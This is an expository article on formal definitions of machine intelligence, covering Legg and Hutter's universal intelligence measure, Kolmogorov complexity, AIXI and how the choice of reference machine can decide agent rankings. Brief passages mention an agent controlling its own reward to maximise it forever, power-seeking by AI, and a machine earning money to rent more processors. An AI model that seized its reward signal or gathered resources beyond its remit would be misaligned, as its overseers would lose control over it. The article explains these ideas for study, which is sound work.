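# Formal Definitions of Machine Intelligence: All Environments, Real Environments and Efficiency

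## Agents, environments and program length

A formal definition of machine intelligence is a mathematical rule that assigns a degree of intelligence to any system, whether a chess program, a language model or a person. Researchers have proposed several such rules and agreed on none. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) compares six definitions of intelligence and notes that in the meantime everyone measures it in their own way. The best-known formal proposal is universal intelligence, which the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007. The idea is still current. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), including Legg and Hutter, place a theoretical "Universal AI" at the far end of a continuum of machine intelligence.

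### Informal definitions

Formal definitions of intelligence start from informal ones. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered about 70 from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. They found three recurring features: an individual interacts with an environment, succeeds at some goal there, and can adapt to different goals and environments. Their own definition combines these features, saying that intelligence measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

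Other definitions in the collection add the condition that resources are limited. The inventor Ray Kurzweil defines intelligence as "the ability to use optimally limited resources – including time – to achieve goals." The computer scientist Pei Wang goes further in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, defining intelligence as the ability of an information-processing system to adapt to its surroundings despite having "insufficient knowledge and resources." Wang uses "insufficient" to mean that the system has a fixed processing capacity and that tasks of any kind can arrive at any moment, with time limits.

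These definitions can lead to different judgments of the same machine. A program that solves every problem by trying all the possibilities on an enormously fast computer achieves goals in a wide range of environments, so Legg and Hutter would rate it highly. Wang would not call it intelligent, because it never has to work with insufficient resources.

No experiment can settle which definition of intelligence is right. Wang and Chen both argue for their definitions using a method from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who faced the same problem with the word "probability" around 1950. Carnap wanted to replace a loose everyday concept with an exact one, and he judged candidates by four standards: similarity to ordinary use, exactness, fruitfulness for research, and simplicity. The standards can conflict. Chen gives the example of defining intelligence as the time someone needs to run 100 metres,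 which is exact and simple but unrelated to what people mean by the word.

### The loop of action, observation and reward

To turn such sentences into mathematics, one has to say what an agent and an environment are. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, take their set-up from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. An agent is anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. The environment is whatever answers those actions. On each turn the environment sends an observation and a reward (a number between 0 and 1), and the agent replies with an action. The exchange builds up a history:

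o₁ r₁ a₁ o₂ r₂ a₂ o₃ r₃ a₃ …

Formally, the agent is a rule, written π, that assigns a probability to each possible next action given the history so far. The environment is a rule, written μ, that assigns a probability to each possible next observation and reward given the history. Neither rule specifies the mechanism that produces these probabilities, so π could describe a neural network, a giant table of answers or a person pressing keys.

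The reward defines the agent's goal. People can explain a task to each other in words, but that does not work with a dog and may not work with a machine. Instead, the environment gives a reward when things go well, and the agent has to discover what produces it. Because the reward is part of the environment, specifying the environment specifies the whole task.

Legg and Hutter illustrate the loop with a game that uses two 50-cent coins. Each round, the player guesses how many heads will come up (0, 1 or 2) and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the number of heads is the observation, and the reward is $1 or nothing. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so a player who always guesses one earns 50 cents a round on average. Always guessing zero or always guessing two earns an average of 25 cents.

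Now suppose each coin lands heads nine times in ten, but the agent isn't told this. Two heads then come up 81% of the time and one head only 18%. An agent that keeps guessing one head does badly, while an agent that keeps count and changes its guess does well. A measure of intelligence should score the second agent higher.

The clean split between agent and environment is an idealisation. Legg and Hutter concede that reward is an interpretation of the world (the pain of touching something hot arises in the person), and that a separate goal system would be more accurate. They include the goal system in the environment for convenience, and not in the agent because an agent that controlled its own reward could give itself the maximum forever. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) drops the split and models the environment as a computation that also runs the agent.

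Wang raises a different objection, that if the environment is a fixed probability rule, the agent can change its rewards but never its environment. This seems too strong, because the rule μ takes the entire history as input, including the agent's past actions. If the agent burns a bridge, the bridge can be gone on the next turn. The agent still cannot change the rule that turns histories into observations.

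### Value: adding up the rewards

An agent's score in one environment has to combine rewards that arrive at different times. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn with one that explores for 80 turns, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per turn. After 100 turns the quick agent leads by 90 to 36. The explorer draws level at turn 640 and leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000 turns. Which agent is better depends on how much weight later rewards get.

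The usual remedy is discounting, which multiplies a reward *i* turns ahead by γ*ⁱ*, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 ten turns away counts for about 0.42, and the agent in effect plans about 20 turns ahead. But any such horizon is too short for some task. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. Legg and Hutter also want a single definition of intelligence, and each choice of γ would give a different one.

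So they put the condition on the environment instead. They admit only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1, and then define value as the expected total:

V(π, μ) = E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …] ≤ 1

Here E stands for the average over everything that might happen when π interacts with μ. The coin game as described breaks the condition, because it pays up to a dollar a round without end. One fix is to shrink the prizes to half a dollar in the first round, a quarter in the second, an eighth in the third and so on, so that they total one dollar. An agent that always guesses one then has a value of 0.5 when the coins are fair. Shrinking the prizes also penalizes slow learning, since an agent that needs ten rounds to notice a bias has less than a thousandth of the prize money left to win.

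### Occam's razor

An agent that meets strange coins has to infer a rule from a few results, and a few results always fit many rules. Legg and Hutter use the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, of the kind found in IQ tests. Almost everyone continues it with 10, following the rule 2k for the k-th number. But the polynomial

2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48

also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four places, and then 58. There is no magic in it. The polynomial equals 2k plus the extra term 2(k−1)(k−2)(k−3)(k−4), which is zero at each of the first four places and 48 at the fifth. Changing the leading 2 in the extra term produces any fifth number one likes. The data cannot choose between these rules, so something else must.

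The usual way to choose among hypotheses consistent with the data is Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest. IQ tests implicitly depend on it when they mark 10 as the correct continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8. The razor can fail in a single case. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and offers them one at a time. The player wins each note by saying "Yes" and loses it by saying "No". By the thirteenth note any sensible player says "Yes", but the questioner had planned from the start to shoot the player for giving that answer. A less intelligent player who says "No" survives by luck. Legg and Hutter conclude that a measure of intelligence should reward correct use of the razor on average, even though it sometimes ends badly.

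*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the mathematics. One can favor a wide range of environments without accepting that simple ones should count for more.

### Kolmogorov complexity

Anyone who uses the razor in a formula needs a number for simplicity. The standard choice is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. For a string of digits x, the definition reads

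K(x) = min { l(p) : U(p) = x }

where p is a program, l(p) is its length in bits, and U is the computer that runs it. The idea carries over from ordinary descriptions. Hutter, in *Algorithmic complexity*, sets a 32-digit string that one can describe as "16 repetitions of 01" beside an irregular one of the same length that presumably has no description shorter than itself.

The contrast is greater for longer strings. A trillion zeros take up 125 gigabytes at one bit each, but the program that prints them needs only a loop and the number one trillion, which takes 40 bits to write. A short program also produces the digits of π forever, as Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) point out in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, even though the digits seem patternless.

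A string of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself, because there are too few short programs. Programs are strings of 0s and 1s, so fewer than 2ᵐ of them are shorter than m bits. Therefore, among strings of a given length, fewer than one in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself, and fewer than one in a million has a program more than twenty bits shorter. For nearly all strings, the shortest program amounts to "print the following" with the whole string attached.

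No program can calculate K for every string. If one could, a short program could use it to go through all strings in order, stop at the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits, and print it. That short program would then have printed a string that no program under a million bits can print. People can still find upper limits on K. Compressing a file with gzip shows that its complexity is no more than the compressed size plus the length of the decompressor. But there is generally no way to tell whether a shorter program exists.

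### The reference machine

The definition of K uses a computer, U, called the reference machine. U must be universal, meaning that with the right program it can imitate any other computer. Program lengths depend on the choice of U, just as a task that takes one line in one programming language can take fifty in another.

Universality limits how much a string's complexity depends on the choice of machine. If U′ is another universal machine, some program q makes it imitate U, so anything U can produce from a program p, U′ can produce from q followed by p. Switching from U to U′ therefore adds at most l(q) bits, the length of q, to the complexity of any string. Grünwald and Vitányi give the example of a Java program that prints x. A LISP program consisting of a Java compiler followed by that Java program also prints x, and the compiler has the same length however long x is. The same argument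 applies with the two machines swapped, so the two measures never differ by more than a constant, a result known as the invariance theorem.

The constant matters less for larger objects. Legg and Hutter say that it is small for reasonable machines. For a sense of scale, *Combinator Golf* describes a tiny programming language in which a program that interprets the language itself takes 236 bits. That is negligible compared with a trillion random digits, but large compared with the coin game, whose rules might fit in a program of similar length. Grünwald and Vitányi say that the theory makes meaningful statements about strings of increasing length, but that the claim that one particular string has complexity b means very little.

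If a computer can calculate an environment's probabilities, the environment also has a complexity, K(μ), which is the length of the shortest program that calculates them. Legg and Hutter give each environment the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit halves the weight. An environment whose shortest program is 30 bits long counts about a thousandth as much as one whose shortest program is 20 bits long. Universal intelligence multiplies an agent's value in each environment by this weight and adds up the results. When a change of reference machine adds a constant to program length, it therefore multiplies or divides the weight by a factor, which is about 10⁷¹ for a constant of 236 bits.

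### Definition and test

Nobody can calculate K in general, so nobody can calculate a score that uses it. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls this the measure's major downside, since it makes the measure a theoretical definition that is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. Legg and Hutter agree that the score can't be calculated but don't consider this a fault. They distinguish a definition of intelligence from a test, which estimates how much of it a system has. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) sketches a test based on their definition, which would run the agent in a large sample of simulated environments and combine the scores.

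Legg and Hutter defend the separation by comparing it with randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random when it has no significant regularity, which means that no program can compress it significantly. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, so people run a set of statistical tests instead, and these can miss a pattern. If mathematicians redefined "random" as "passes these tests", anyone could build a sequence with a regular pattern that passes them all, and it would count as random. Legg and Hutter therefore advise keeping the strong definition and looking for better tests.

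The same danger applies to intelligence. In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence as what intelligence tests measure. Legg and Hutter describe a machine that would exploit such a definition with special-purpose routines for number sequences, shape patterns and verbal analogies. It might earn a respectable IQ score but be nearly useless at anything else.

Still, the comparison holds only if the definition is right and only the tests fall short. That is a fair assumption for randomness, but Wang and others dispute the definition of intelligence, so when a test gives an absurd ranking, either the test or the definition may be wrong.

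### Three choices

Every definition that scores agents by their success in environments must specify which environments count, how much weight each one gets, and which resources it penalises the agent for using. These might be computation, the experience an agent needs before it performs well, or the knowledge its designers built in. Legg and Hutter's definition does not penalise computation, but its cap on total reward does penalise slow learning.

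Two very simple agents in the coin game with shrinking prizes are enough to make all three choices matter. One always guesses one head. The other guesses one head in the first round and then repeats the number of heads from the previous round. They play first with fair coins and then with trick coins that have heads on both sides.

| Agent | Value with fair coins | Value with two-headed coins |
|---|---|---|
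| Always guesses one | 0.50 | 0 |
| Repeats the last result | 0.44 | 0.50 |

If only fair coins count, the agent that always guesses one is more intelligent than the repeater. If trick coins are included at equal weight, the repeater is more intelligent, with an average of 0.47 against 0.25. The constant guesser comes out ahead again if fair coins weigh more than eight times as much as trick coins, which under Legg and Hutter's weighting means that the program for fair coins is more than three bits shorter. Counting computation can also reverse the ranking. The repeater has to store and look up the last result, and if that doubles its computation and the definition divides success by computation, its average at equal weights falls to 0.23, just below the constant guesser's 0.25.

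## Universal intelligence: scoring an agent in every computable environment

Legg and Hutter put value and program length together in one formula. They define the universal intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ whose rewards never total more than 1. Here K(μ) is the length of the environment's shortest program, which sets its weight, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there. The agent starts every environment with an empty history, so nothing it earns or learns in one carries over to another.

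Scores lie between 0 and 1. They cannot exceed 1 because no value exceeds 1 and the weights total at most 1. If every string of bits were a program for a different environment, the weights would have an infinite sum, because there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, each with weight 2⁻ⁿ, so every length would add 1 to the total. Legg and Hutter therefore use a reference machine on which no program is the beginning of a longer program. For example, if 01 is a program, then 010 and 0111 are not. This restriction leaves few enough programs to keep the total within 1.

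The weights have to be unequal. There are infinitely many computable environments, so giving them all the same positive weight would make the weights add up to infinity. (For this reason Legg and Hutter also dismiss objections from the "no free lunch" theorem, which concerns equal weights.)

### Why the environments must be computable

Legg and Hutter want the range of environments to be as wide as possible, because they see flexibility as one of the main differences between people and the machines of the time. If someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

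Legg and Hutter include only the rules for producing observations and rewards whose probabilities a computer can calculate. This excludes most possible rules, because there are more rules than finite descriptions, so most have no program and therefore no complexity K. No computer could test an agent in the excluded environments, and most would have too little structure for an agent to learn anything. Infinitely many rules remain, with no upper limit on their complexity. They can involve chance, since a very short program can state that heads has probability one half.

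One objection is that the physical universe might not be computable. Legg and Hutter reply that no law of standard physics is uncomputable. Quantum computers may be faster than ordinary ones, but they cannot compute anything that an ordinary computer couldn't, given enough time. If physicists found an uncomputable process, one could extend the definition to a stronger model of computation. Even without that change, computable approximations of the universe would remain very accurate, so an agent that did well in computable environments would probably do well in the real one.

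The reply seems good enough for scoring machines. Any trial of an agent produces a finite record that some computable environment could also have produced. An agent's results could therefore never show that the universe is uncomputable.

### Why total reward has a cap

The cap of 1 on total reward replaces discounting, which keeps the total finite and determines how much later rewards count. With the cap, each environment's reward schedule does both. Legg and Hutter also considered a discount with no adjustable rate, which divides a reward *i* turns ahead by *i*². Under this rule an agent looks ahead in proportion to its age, much as people of age *k* seldom plan for more than the next *k* years. Legg and Hutter preferred the cap because it is simpler and more general.

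The same game then appears in the sum many times. One version of the coin game halves its prizes each round, another shrinks them by a thousandth each round, and each version has the weight of its own program. Nobody has to pick a single discount rate, but the balance between early and late rewards still depends on which payment schedules have short programs.

Some critics find a cap on total reward natural for a game such as chess but ask why it should hold for the universe. Legg and Hutter answer that the cap applies only to the goal system that turns states of the world into rewards, not to the universe itself. This works for most goals. For example, a designer can shrink the rewards a robot gets for its deliveries so that the total stays under the cap. But the cap excludes any goal that values every future day equally, such as keeping a patient alive for as long as possible, because equal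 rewards that never stop will eventually exceed any limit.

### Complexity and difficulty

Universal intelligence gives simple environments the most weight. But the psychologist Linda Gottfredson describes general intelligence as the ability to deal with cognitive complexity, which suggests that the hardest problems should count most.

But a complex environment need not be hard. Legg and Hutter imagine one that has a long program because its actions and observations are related in many ways, but that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. An environment is difficult when even the simplest good strategy for it is complicated, whereas K measures the length of a description of the whole environment, including parts that don't affect reward.

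Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity because they want to reward agents for using Occam's razor. An agent that assumes it is in the simplest environment that fits its history does well on average only if simple environments have more weight. Weighting environments by difficulty would remove this reward for using Occam's razor.

Some environments give the same reward whatever the agent does. They add the same amount to every agent's score, so they don't affect the ranking, but they raise even a useless agent's score above zero.

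### Five agents

Legg and Hutter check the formula on a series of agents whose ranking seems clear in advance. An agent that acts at random ranks lowest. It fails to exploit even simple regularities, and only an agent trying to fail would score lower.

Deep Blue also scores very low. It plays chess very well, but chess is one environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. If the shortest program for chess with an opponent were 1,000 bits long, a perfect record would add only about 10⁻³⁰¹ to the score.

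A simple table learner records which rewards followed which actions for each observation it has seen. Nine times in ten it picks the action that has had the highest average reward on the following turn, and otherwise it acts at random. Almost any environment has some structure that this method can exploit, so Legg and Hutter rank the table learner above both Deep Blue and the random agent.

They then describe an environment in which the table learner does badly. The agent can choose "up" or "down" and observes only its reward. On turn k it receives 2⁻ᵏ if its last action differed from the one before, and nothing otherwise. The best strategy is to alternate, which earns 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32 + … = 0.25 in total. The table learner cannot find this strategy because its table doesn't record its previous action. It does worse than the random agent, which switches half the time and earns 0.125 on average.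 The table learner mostly repeats whichever action happened to pay first, and earns about 0.09 if it starts with no preference.

The next agent keeps statistics for each combination of its last two actions, observations and rewards. It can learn that "down" brings a reward after "up", and "up" after "down". (Its table must record only whether a reward came, not the amount, because the amounts shrink every turn and never repeat.) But seven-eighths of the total reward is gone before the table can help, so the agent collects at most about 0.14. An environment that gave out its rewards more slowly would give the agent time to build a larger lead.

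Longer memory does not help an agent that looks only at the next reward. Legg and Hutter show this with a playground slide. At the bottom, the agent can rest, which earns 2⁻ᵏ⁻⁴ on turn k, or climb, which earns nothing. From the top, it slides down on the next turn whatever it does, and sliding on turn k earns 2⁻ᵏ. If resting now earns 1 point, resting for two turns earns 1.5, while climbing and then sliding earns 8. Both table learners still tend to stay at the bottom, because resting always earns more than climbing on the next turn.

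The fifth agent adds up its estimates for the next two rewards and picks the action with the highest total, so it climbs. It would not climb a taller slide that took two turns of climbing without reward, but an agent that planned three turns ahead would.

The order is intuitive, but Legg and Hutter do not fully prove it. They argue that the agent with the longer memory should generally score higher because it can adapt to any regularity that the simple table learner can. That is true in the long run, but a table with more rows takes longer to fill, and the capped rewards penalise slow learning. The agent with the shorter memory can therefore score higher in environments where only the last observation matters. Proving that the agent with the longer memory scores higher overall would require adding up gains and losses over all environments. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that such comparisons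 are usually difficult for more complex agents.

### AIXI

At the top of the scale is AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined some years earlier. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, give a short argument for why no agent can score higher. They combine all the environments into a single one, called ξ:

ξ = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · μ, so that Υ(π) = V(π, ξ)

One can think of ξ as drawing an environment at random, with simpler ones more likely, and placing the agent in it. The agent's expected reward equals its universal intelligence. AIXI maximizes this expected reward, so it has the highest score.

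AIXI scores highest on universal intelligence, but this is not independent evidence for the measure. Legg and Hutter derived the measure from an earlier ranking of agents, which Hutter had constructed to reflect AIXI's equations.

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes AIXI's choice of action on turn k in one line, which in shortened form reads

aₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) Σ 2^(−l(q))

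The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs q that reproduce everything the agent has seen so far and then produce a particular imagined future. AIXI learns by excluding programs that contradict the history. The bracket is the total reward in that future, up to the last turn m of the agent's life. The other sums average over what the environment might do, and each "max" picks the agent's best action at that point, much as a chess program alternates between its own moves and its opponent's replies. AIXI takes the first action of the best plan and repeats the calculation on the next turn.

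The coin game with halving prizes shows the method on a small scale. Suppose that only two environments exist, fair coins and two-headed coins, and that the program for fair coins is three bits shorter. Fair coins then start out eight times as likely. In the first round the best guess is one head, which wins with probability 0.44, against 0.33 for two heads. If two heads come up, the odds on fair coins fall from 8:1 to 2:1, because fair coins produce that result only a quarter of the time, and two heads becomes the better guess. Once a tail appears, the agent rules out two-headed coins and guesses one head from then on.

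| Agent | Value with fair coins | Value with two-headed coins | Weighted total (weights 1 and 1/8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses one | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Repeats the last result | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always guesses two | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Uses AIXI's method | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

AIXI's method has the highest total but is not the best in either environment, because an agent that happens to suit an environment from the start will beat it there.

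In the coin game, the agent sees the coins whatever it guesses. In other environments, it may have to try an action to find out what the action does. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI needs no separate rule for such experiments, because an experiment that could lead to higher rewards later already has a higher expected total reward. Once AIXI is sufficiently certain about its environment, it stops experimenting.

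*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an earlier presentation of the theory, says that AIXI has no adjustable parameters and assumes only that the environment is drawn from a computable distribution. But Genewein and colleagues say that tasks without a fixed end have no uniquely best way to trade early rewards against late ones, so someone has to choose a horizon or a discounting scheme. Someone also has to choose the reference machine, and *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that AIXI can score near zero when the score is computed with a different reference machine from its own.

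### Why AIXI cannot be built

No computer can run AIXI. Its weights depend on program lengths that nobody can calculate in general, and even if the weights were known, planning would take far too long. Hutter described the version with a fixed lifetime as "limit-computable", meaning that a program could choose an action, keep revising it and eventually settle on the right one, though nobody would know when it had settled.

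*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that the standard version with an unlimited lifetime fails even this weaker test. One obstacle is that when two actions are equally good, a program whose estimates keep shifting may switch between them forever, although either would do. The other is that the usual way of calculating value considers only futures in which the interaction never stops. Leike and Hutter obtained a limit-computable agent by changing that calculation and accepting any action within a small margin of the best.

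Researchers have also built much cruder approximations. Hutter reports that one of them learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. According to Genewein and colleagues, brute-force versions need rapidly growing amounts of computation for steady improvements in intelligence.

AIXI is uncomputable, so none of the computable environments it considers can contain it. It therefore cannot consider the possibility that its surroundings contain another AIXI, or that it is itself part of the world. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches a screen and presses buttons but does not believe that the game is simulating the player.

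The most direct repair is to have the agent predict its own actions by the same method it uses for observations. Wyeth and Hutter proved that this can fail in one of the simplest environments, where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. For some sequences of actions, the repaired agent never learns this rule, although it might never choose such a sequence itself. Genewein and colleagues credit *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) with a broader solution, in which the agent reasons about environments that can contain other universal agents.

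This problem affects AIXI as an ideal more than the scores of real machines. Every program people can run is computable, so a world full of such programs is also computable, and the formula includes it.

### One scale for all machines

Legg and Hutter claim that their measure places all agents, from random to perfect, on a single scale, though they don't say where a person would fall. An IQ score cannot do this, because it gives a person's position relative to a population whose average is set at 100. A relative score would suit machines poorly, since some may be many orders of magnitude better than others and the population of machines changes every year.

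Legg and Hutter also claim that the measure is not centred on humans. IQ tests depend on people's decisions about how much logic, language and visual reasoning should count. In the Turing test, where a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation, the machine can do better by faking typing errors and pretending to be slow at arithmetic. In one contest a judge took a human for a machine because "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare". Universal intelligence is based on computation instead of these human standards. All general models of computation proposed so far can compute the same things, which suggests to them that computation is not the product of any one culture. They add that a broader well-defined measure would have to include problems that no computer can generate.

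The case for generality is strong, but the claim to be unbiased is weaker because the weights depend on the reference machine, as Legg and Hutter admit. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) objects that adding up weighted values assumes that success in different environments is comparable, a problem that would remain even if everyone agreed on a machine. If one agent is better at navigation and another at negotiation, the formula will always rate one as more intelligent or the two as equal. Someone who thinks these are separate kinds of intelligence will see no reason to expect a single answer.

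Genewein and colleagues also concede that average performance over all computable worlds may not be the right measure for systems meant to be useful in this one. They suggest one could restrict the tasks to those of current or future human interest. Under a strict limit, AIXI would lose many of its optimality guarantees, while a softer version would only give such tasks more weight.

### The Chinese room

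The formula scores only what an agent does. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued against the idea that behavior is enough. He described a person in a room who answers messages in Chinese by following a rule book. To people outside, the room seems to understand Chinese, even though the person inside understands none of it.

Legg and Hutter reply that understanding matters to them only if it measurably affects performance. If it doesn't, they do not see how one would define it. If it does so in some well-defined situation, their measure already includes that situation and therefore partly measures understanding. They say the same about consciousness, creativity and emotion, and they refuse to penalize an agent for being inefficient or for relying on a gigantic look-up table.

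The formula includes every such situation, but it may give the relevant ones almost no weight. An environment that holds a conversation in Chinese needs a long program, so two agents could differ greatly in how well they converse and still have nearly the same score.

The reply also does not refute Searle's claim that a system can behave as if it understood without understanding. Legg and Hutter do not deny this claim, and say they want to measure what machines can do. That is a reasonable aim, but anyone who thinks that intelligence includes understanding will find that their definition departs from ordinary use, and closeness to ordinary use was one of Carnap's standards for a good definition.

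### Intelligence and power

Another objection is that Legg and Hutter's informal definition is too broad. The essay *“Intelligence” vs. other capabilities and resources* points out that a billion dollars would greatly increase a person's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments without making them more intelligent in the usual sense.

The objection works against the informal sentence but not against the formula, where the agent is only the rule π that turns histories into actions. Money and allies are part of the environment. The sum already includes environments in which the player starts out rich and others in which the player starts out poor, and these are the same for every agent. Giving an agent money moves it from one of these environments to another but leaves π, and therefore the score, unchanged. Similarly, an extra queen may let a weak chess player beat a strong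 one, but it does not improve the weak player's judgment.

Power has a formal definition of its own. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) starts from the "average optimal value" of a state *s*:

average over goals R of V*(s, R)

Here V*(s, R) is the most reward that any strategy can expect to collect from state *s* when R is the goal. States that leave many options open get a high average. The work then adjusts this formula to fix some technical problems, but power still measures how well the best strategy could do from a given state across many goals. It doesn't depend on an agent's own skill, whereas universal intelligence averages one agent's actual performance over environments.

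To apply the distinction, one has to decide where the agent ends and the environment begins. Physical strength belongs to the environment, since the same signal lifts more when it goes to a stronger arm. Charm belongs to the agent to the extent that it consists of choosing the right words. Whether knowledge belongs to the agent depends on when the scoring starts. If the agent is a trained language model, everything it learned in training is part of π. Genewein and colleagues note that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so one should compare it with a model's architecture and training method. One should compare a trained model with an AIXI that has already seen the same data.

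Computing power is the hardest case. The formula does not penalise computation, so if a company buys hardware that lets its program search further before each move, the agent's rule π changes and the score can rise. In the formula, this can happen only before scoring starts, because nothing in an environment can alter π. A real machine could earn money and rent more processors, and its power would then have made it more intelligent.

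## How the reference machine decides the ranking

Legg and Hutter admit that changing the reference machine can change which of two agents scores higher, but they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine is simple. *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) shows that without this condition, any computable environment can be made to determine an agent's score almost entirely by choosing a suitable reference machine.

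### A machine that favours chess

The proof constructs the machine. Take any reference machine, call it the old machine, and pick an environment, say chess against a fixed opponent. The new machine reads its program from left to right and follows these rules:

- If the program is the single digit 1, run chess.
- If the program starts with between one and ten 0s and then a 1, run forever without producing anything.
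- If the program starts with eleven 0s, skip them and run the rest as the old machine would.

The new machine is universal, because it can run every program of the old one with eleven extra bits. Chess now has a one-bit program, so its weight is 1/2. The shortest program for every other environment is eleven bits longer than before, which divides its weight by 2¹¹, or 2,048. The old weights totaled at most 1, so the new weights of all the other environments total less than 0.0005. Hibbard's proof works for any number *n* of blocked zeros. Setting *n* = 10 is enough to keep the total for the other environments under 0.001, and *n* = 20 would keep it under one in two million.

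An agent's score on the new machine is therefore

new score = ½ × (value in chess) + (old score from all other environments) / 2,048

Deep Blue, which came near the bottom of Legg and Hutter's list, scores at least 0.5 on the new reference machine if it wins every game. A table learner that scored 0.3 on the old machine but loses every game now scores about 0.00015.

This is consistent with the invariance theorem. The constant for moving to the new machine is eleven bits here, so every agent keeps at least 1/2,048 of its old score. A score can still fall from 0.9 to 0.0005 within that bound.

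### AIXI on the wrong machine

AIXI has the highest possible score only on its own reference machine. Hibbard pointed out that on another machine an ordinary agent can beat it. AIXI is uncomputable, but everything it would do in its first ten turns, for every way those turns could go, fits in a finite table, so some program contains that table. An environment can use the table to reward an agent only when it does something AIXI would not do, and can give all its reward within the ten turns. AIXI gets no reward there, and changing its strategy doesn't help, because the table already includes the changes. An agent that always picks a different action from the one in the table gets all the reward. If this environment replaces chess in the construction above, that agent scores at least 0.5 and AIXI less than 0.0005.

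Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter took this much further in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They need only one turn to defeat AIXI. Their environment pays the maximum forever if the agent's first action differs from AIXI's, and nothing forever if it is the same. Give that environment 99.9% of the weight, and AIXI scores at most 0.001 while any agent with a different first move scores at least 0.999. (Leike and Hutter use discounting instead of a cap on rewards, but their scores also lie between 0 and 1.)

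Leike and Hutter also asked what happens if AIXI itself uses a bad reference machine. AIXI treats the weights as its initial probabilities, so unusual weights make it act strangely. For any computable strategy, such as doing nothing, there is an environment that behaves like the usual mixture of all environments while the agent follows the strategy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. Leike and Hutter call weights that strongly favor this environment a "dogmatic prior".

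Suppose AIXI starts out considering this punishing environment a hundred times as likely as the usual mixture. It can't learn which of the two it is in by sticking to the strategy, because they behave identically until it deviates. If it deviates, it has only about a 1% chance of escaping punishment, so its expected reward is below 0.01. AIXI will therefore keep doing nothing as long as it expects that to earn more than 0.01, and it will never find out whether the threat is real.

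In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent earns a reward for each digit of a binary sequence it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow a strategy that gets only every third digit right, which is worse than random guessing. The prior doesn't have this effect if AIXI maximizes only the next reward, because later punishments then don't affect its choice. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also describes a set of weights under which AIXItl, a computable variant of AIXI, takes no actions.

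Leike and Hutter conclude that an AIXI that uses a bad enough machine scores arbitrarily close to the minimum on the original machine. They also conclude that for any computable agent, there is a machine on which it scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. Hibbard's construction illustrates the second result. If half the weight is on an environment that gives its full reward to an agent that does nothing, no agent can beat the idle one by more than 0.0005. Leike and Hutter call the measure "entirely subjective" for this reason.

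The choice of reference machine affects prediction much less than it affects action. When a predictor guesses the digits of a computable sequence, changing the machine changes the bound on the number of mistakes by a constant, and the predictor sees each digit whether or not it guessed correctly. An agent sees only the consequences of the actions it takes, so if its initial weights lead it to avoid an action, it may never get the evidence that would correct those weights.

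More exploration would help. Leike and Hutter describe an agent, BayesExp, that adds extra experiments to AIXI's method. Its average performance approaches the best achievable in every computable environment, whichever machine it uses. But they doubt that approaching the best achievable performance is a good standard. The best achievable performance depends on where the agent is, so an agent can meet the standard by entering a trap where its actions no longer matter. BayesExp also has to try actions that it expects to be very harmful or dangerous. And long-run performance is a poor guide to a score that counts total reward from the first turn.

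### Ranking agents without weights

Comparing agents environment by environment would avoid the need for weights. An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter later proved that every agent is Pareto optimal when all computable environments count, so this property does not distinguish AIXI from any other agent.

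No rival can do at least as well as the idle agent in every environment and better in at least one. Such a rival would have to behave differently from the idle agent at some point, so there is a history after which the idle agent does nothing and the rival acts. Some environment reproduces exactly that history, then gives the maximum reward forever if the agent does nothing and zero forever if it acts. The idle agent does better than the rival there. This environment is computable because it only has to store a finite history and one action.

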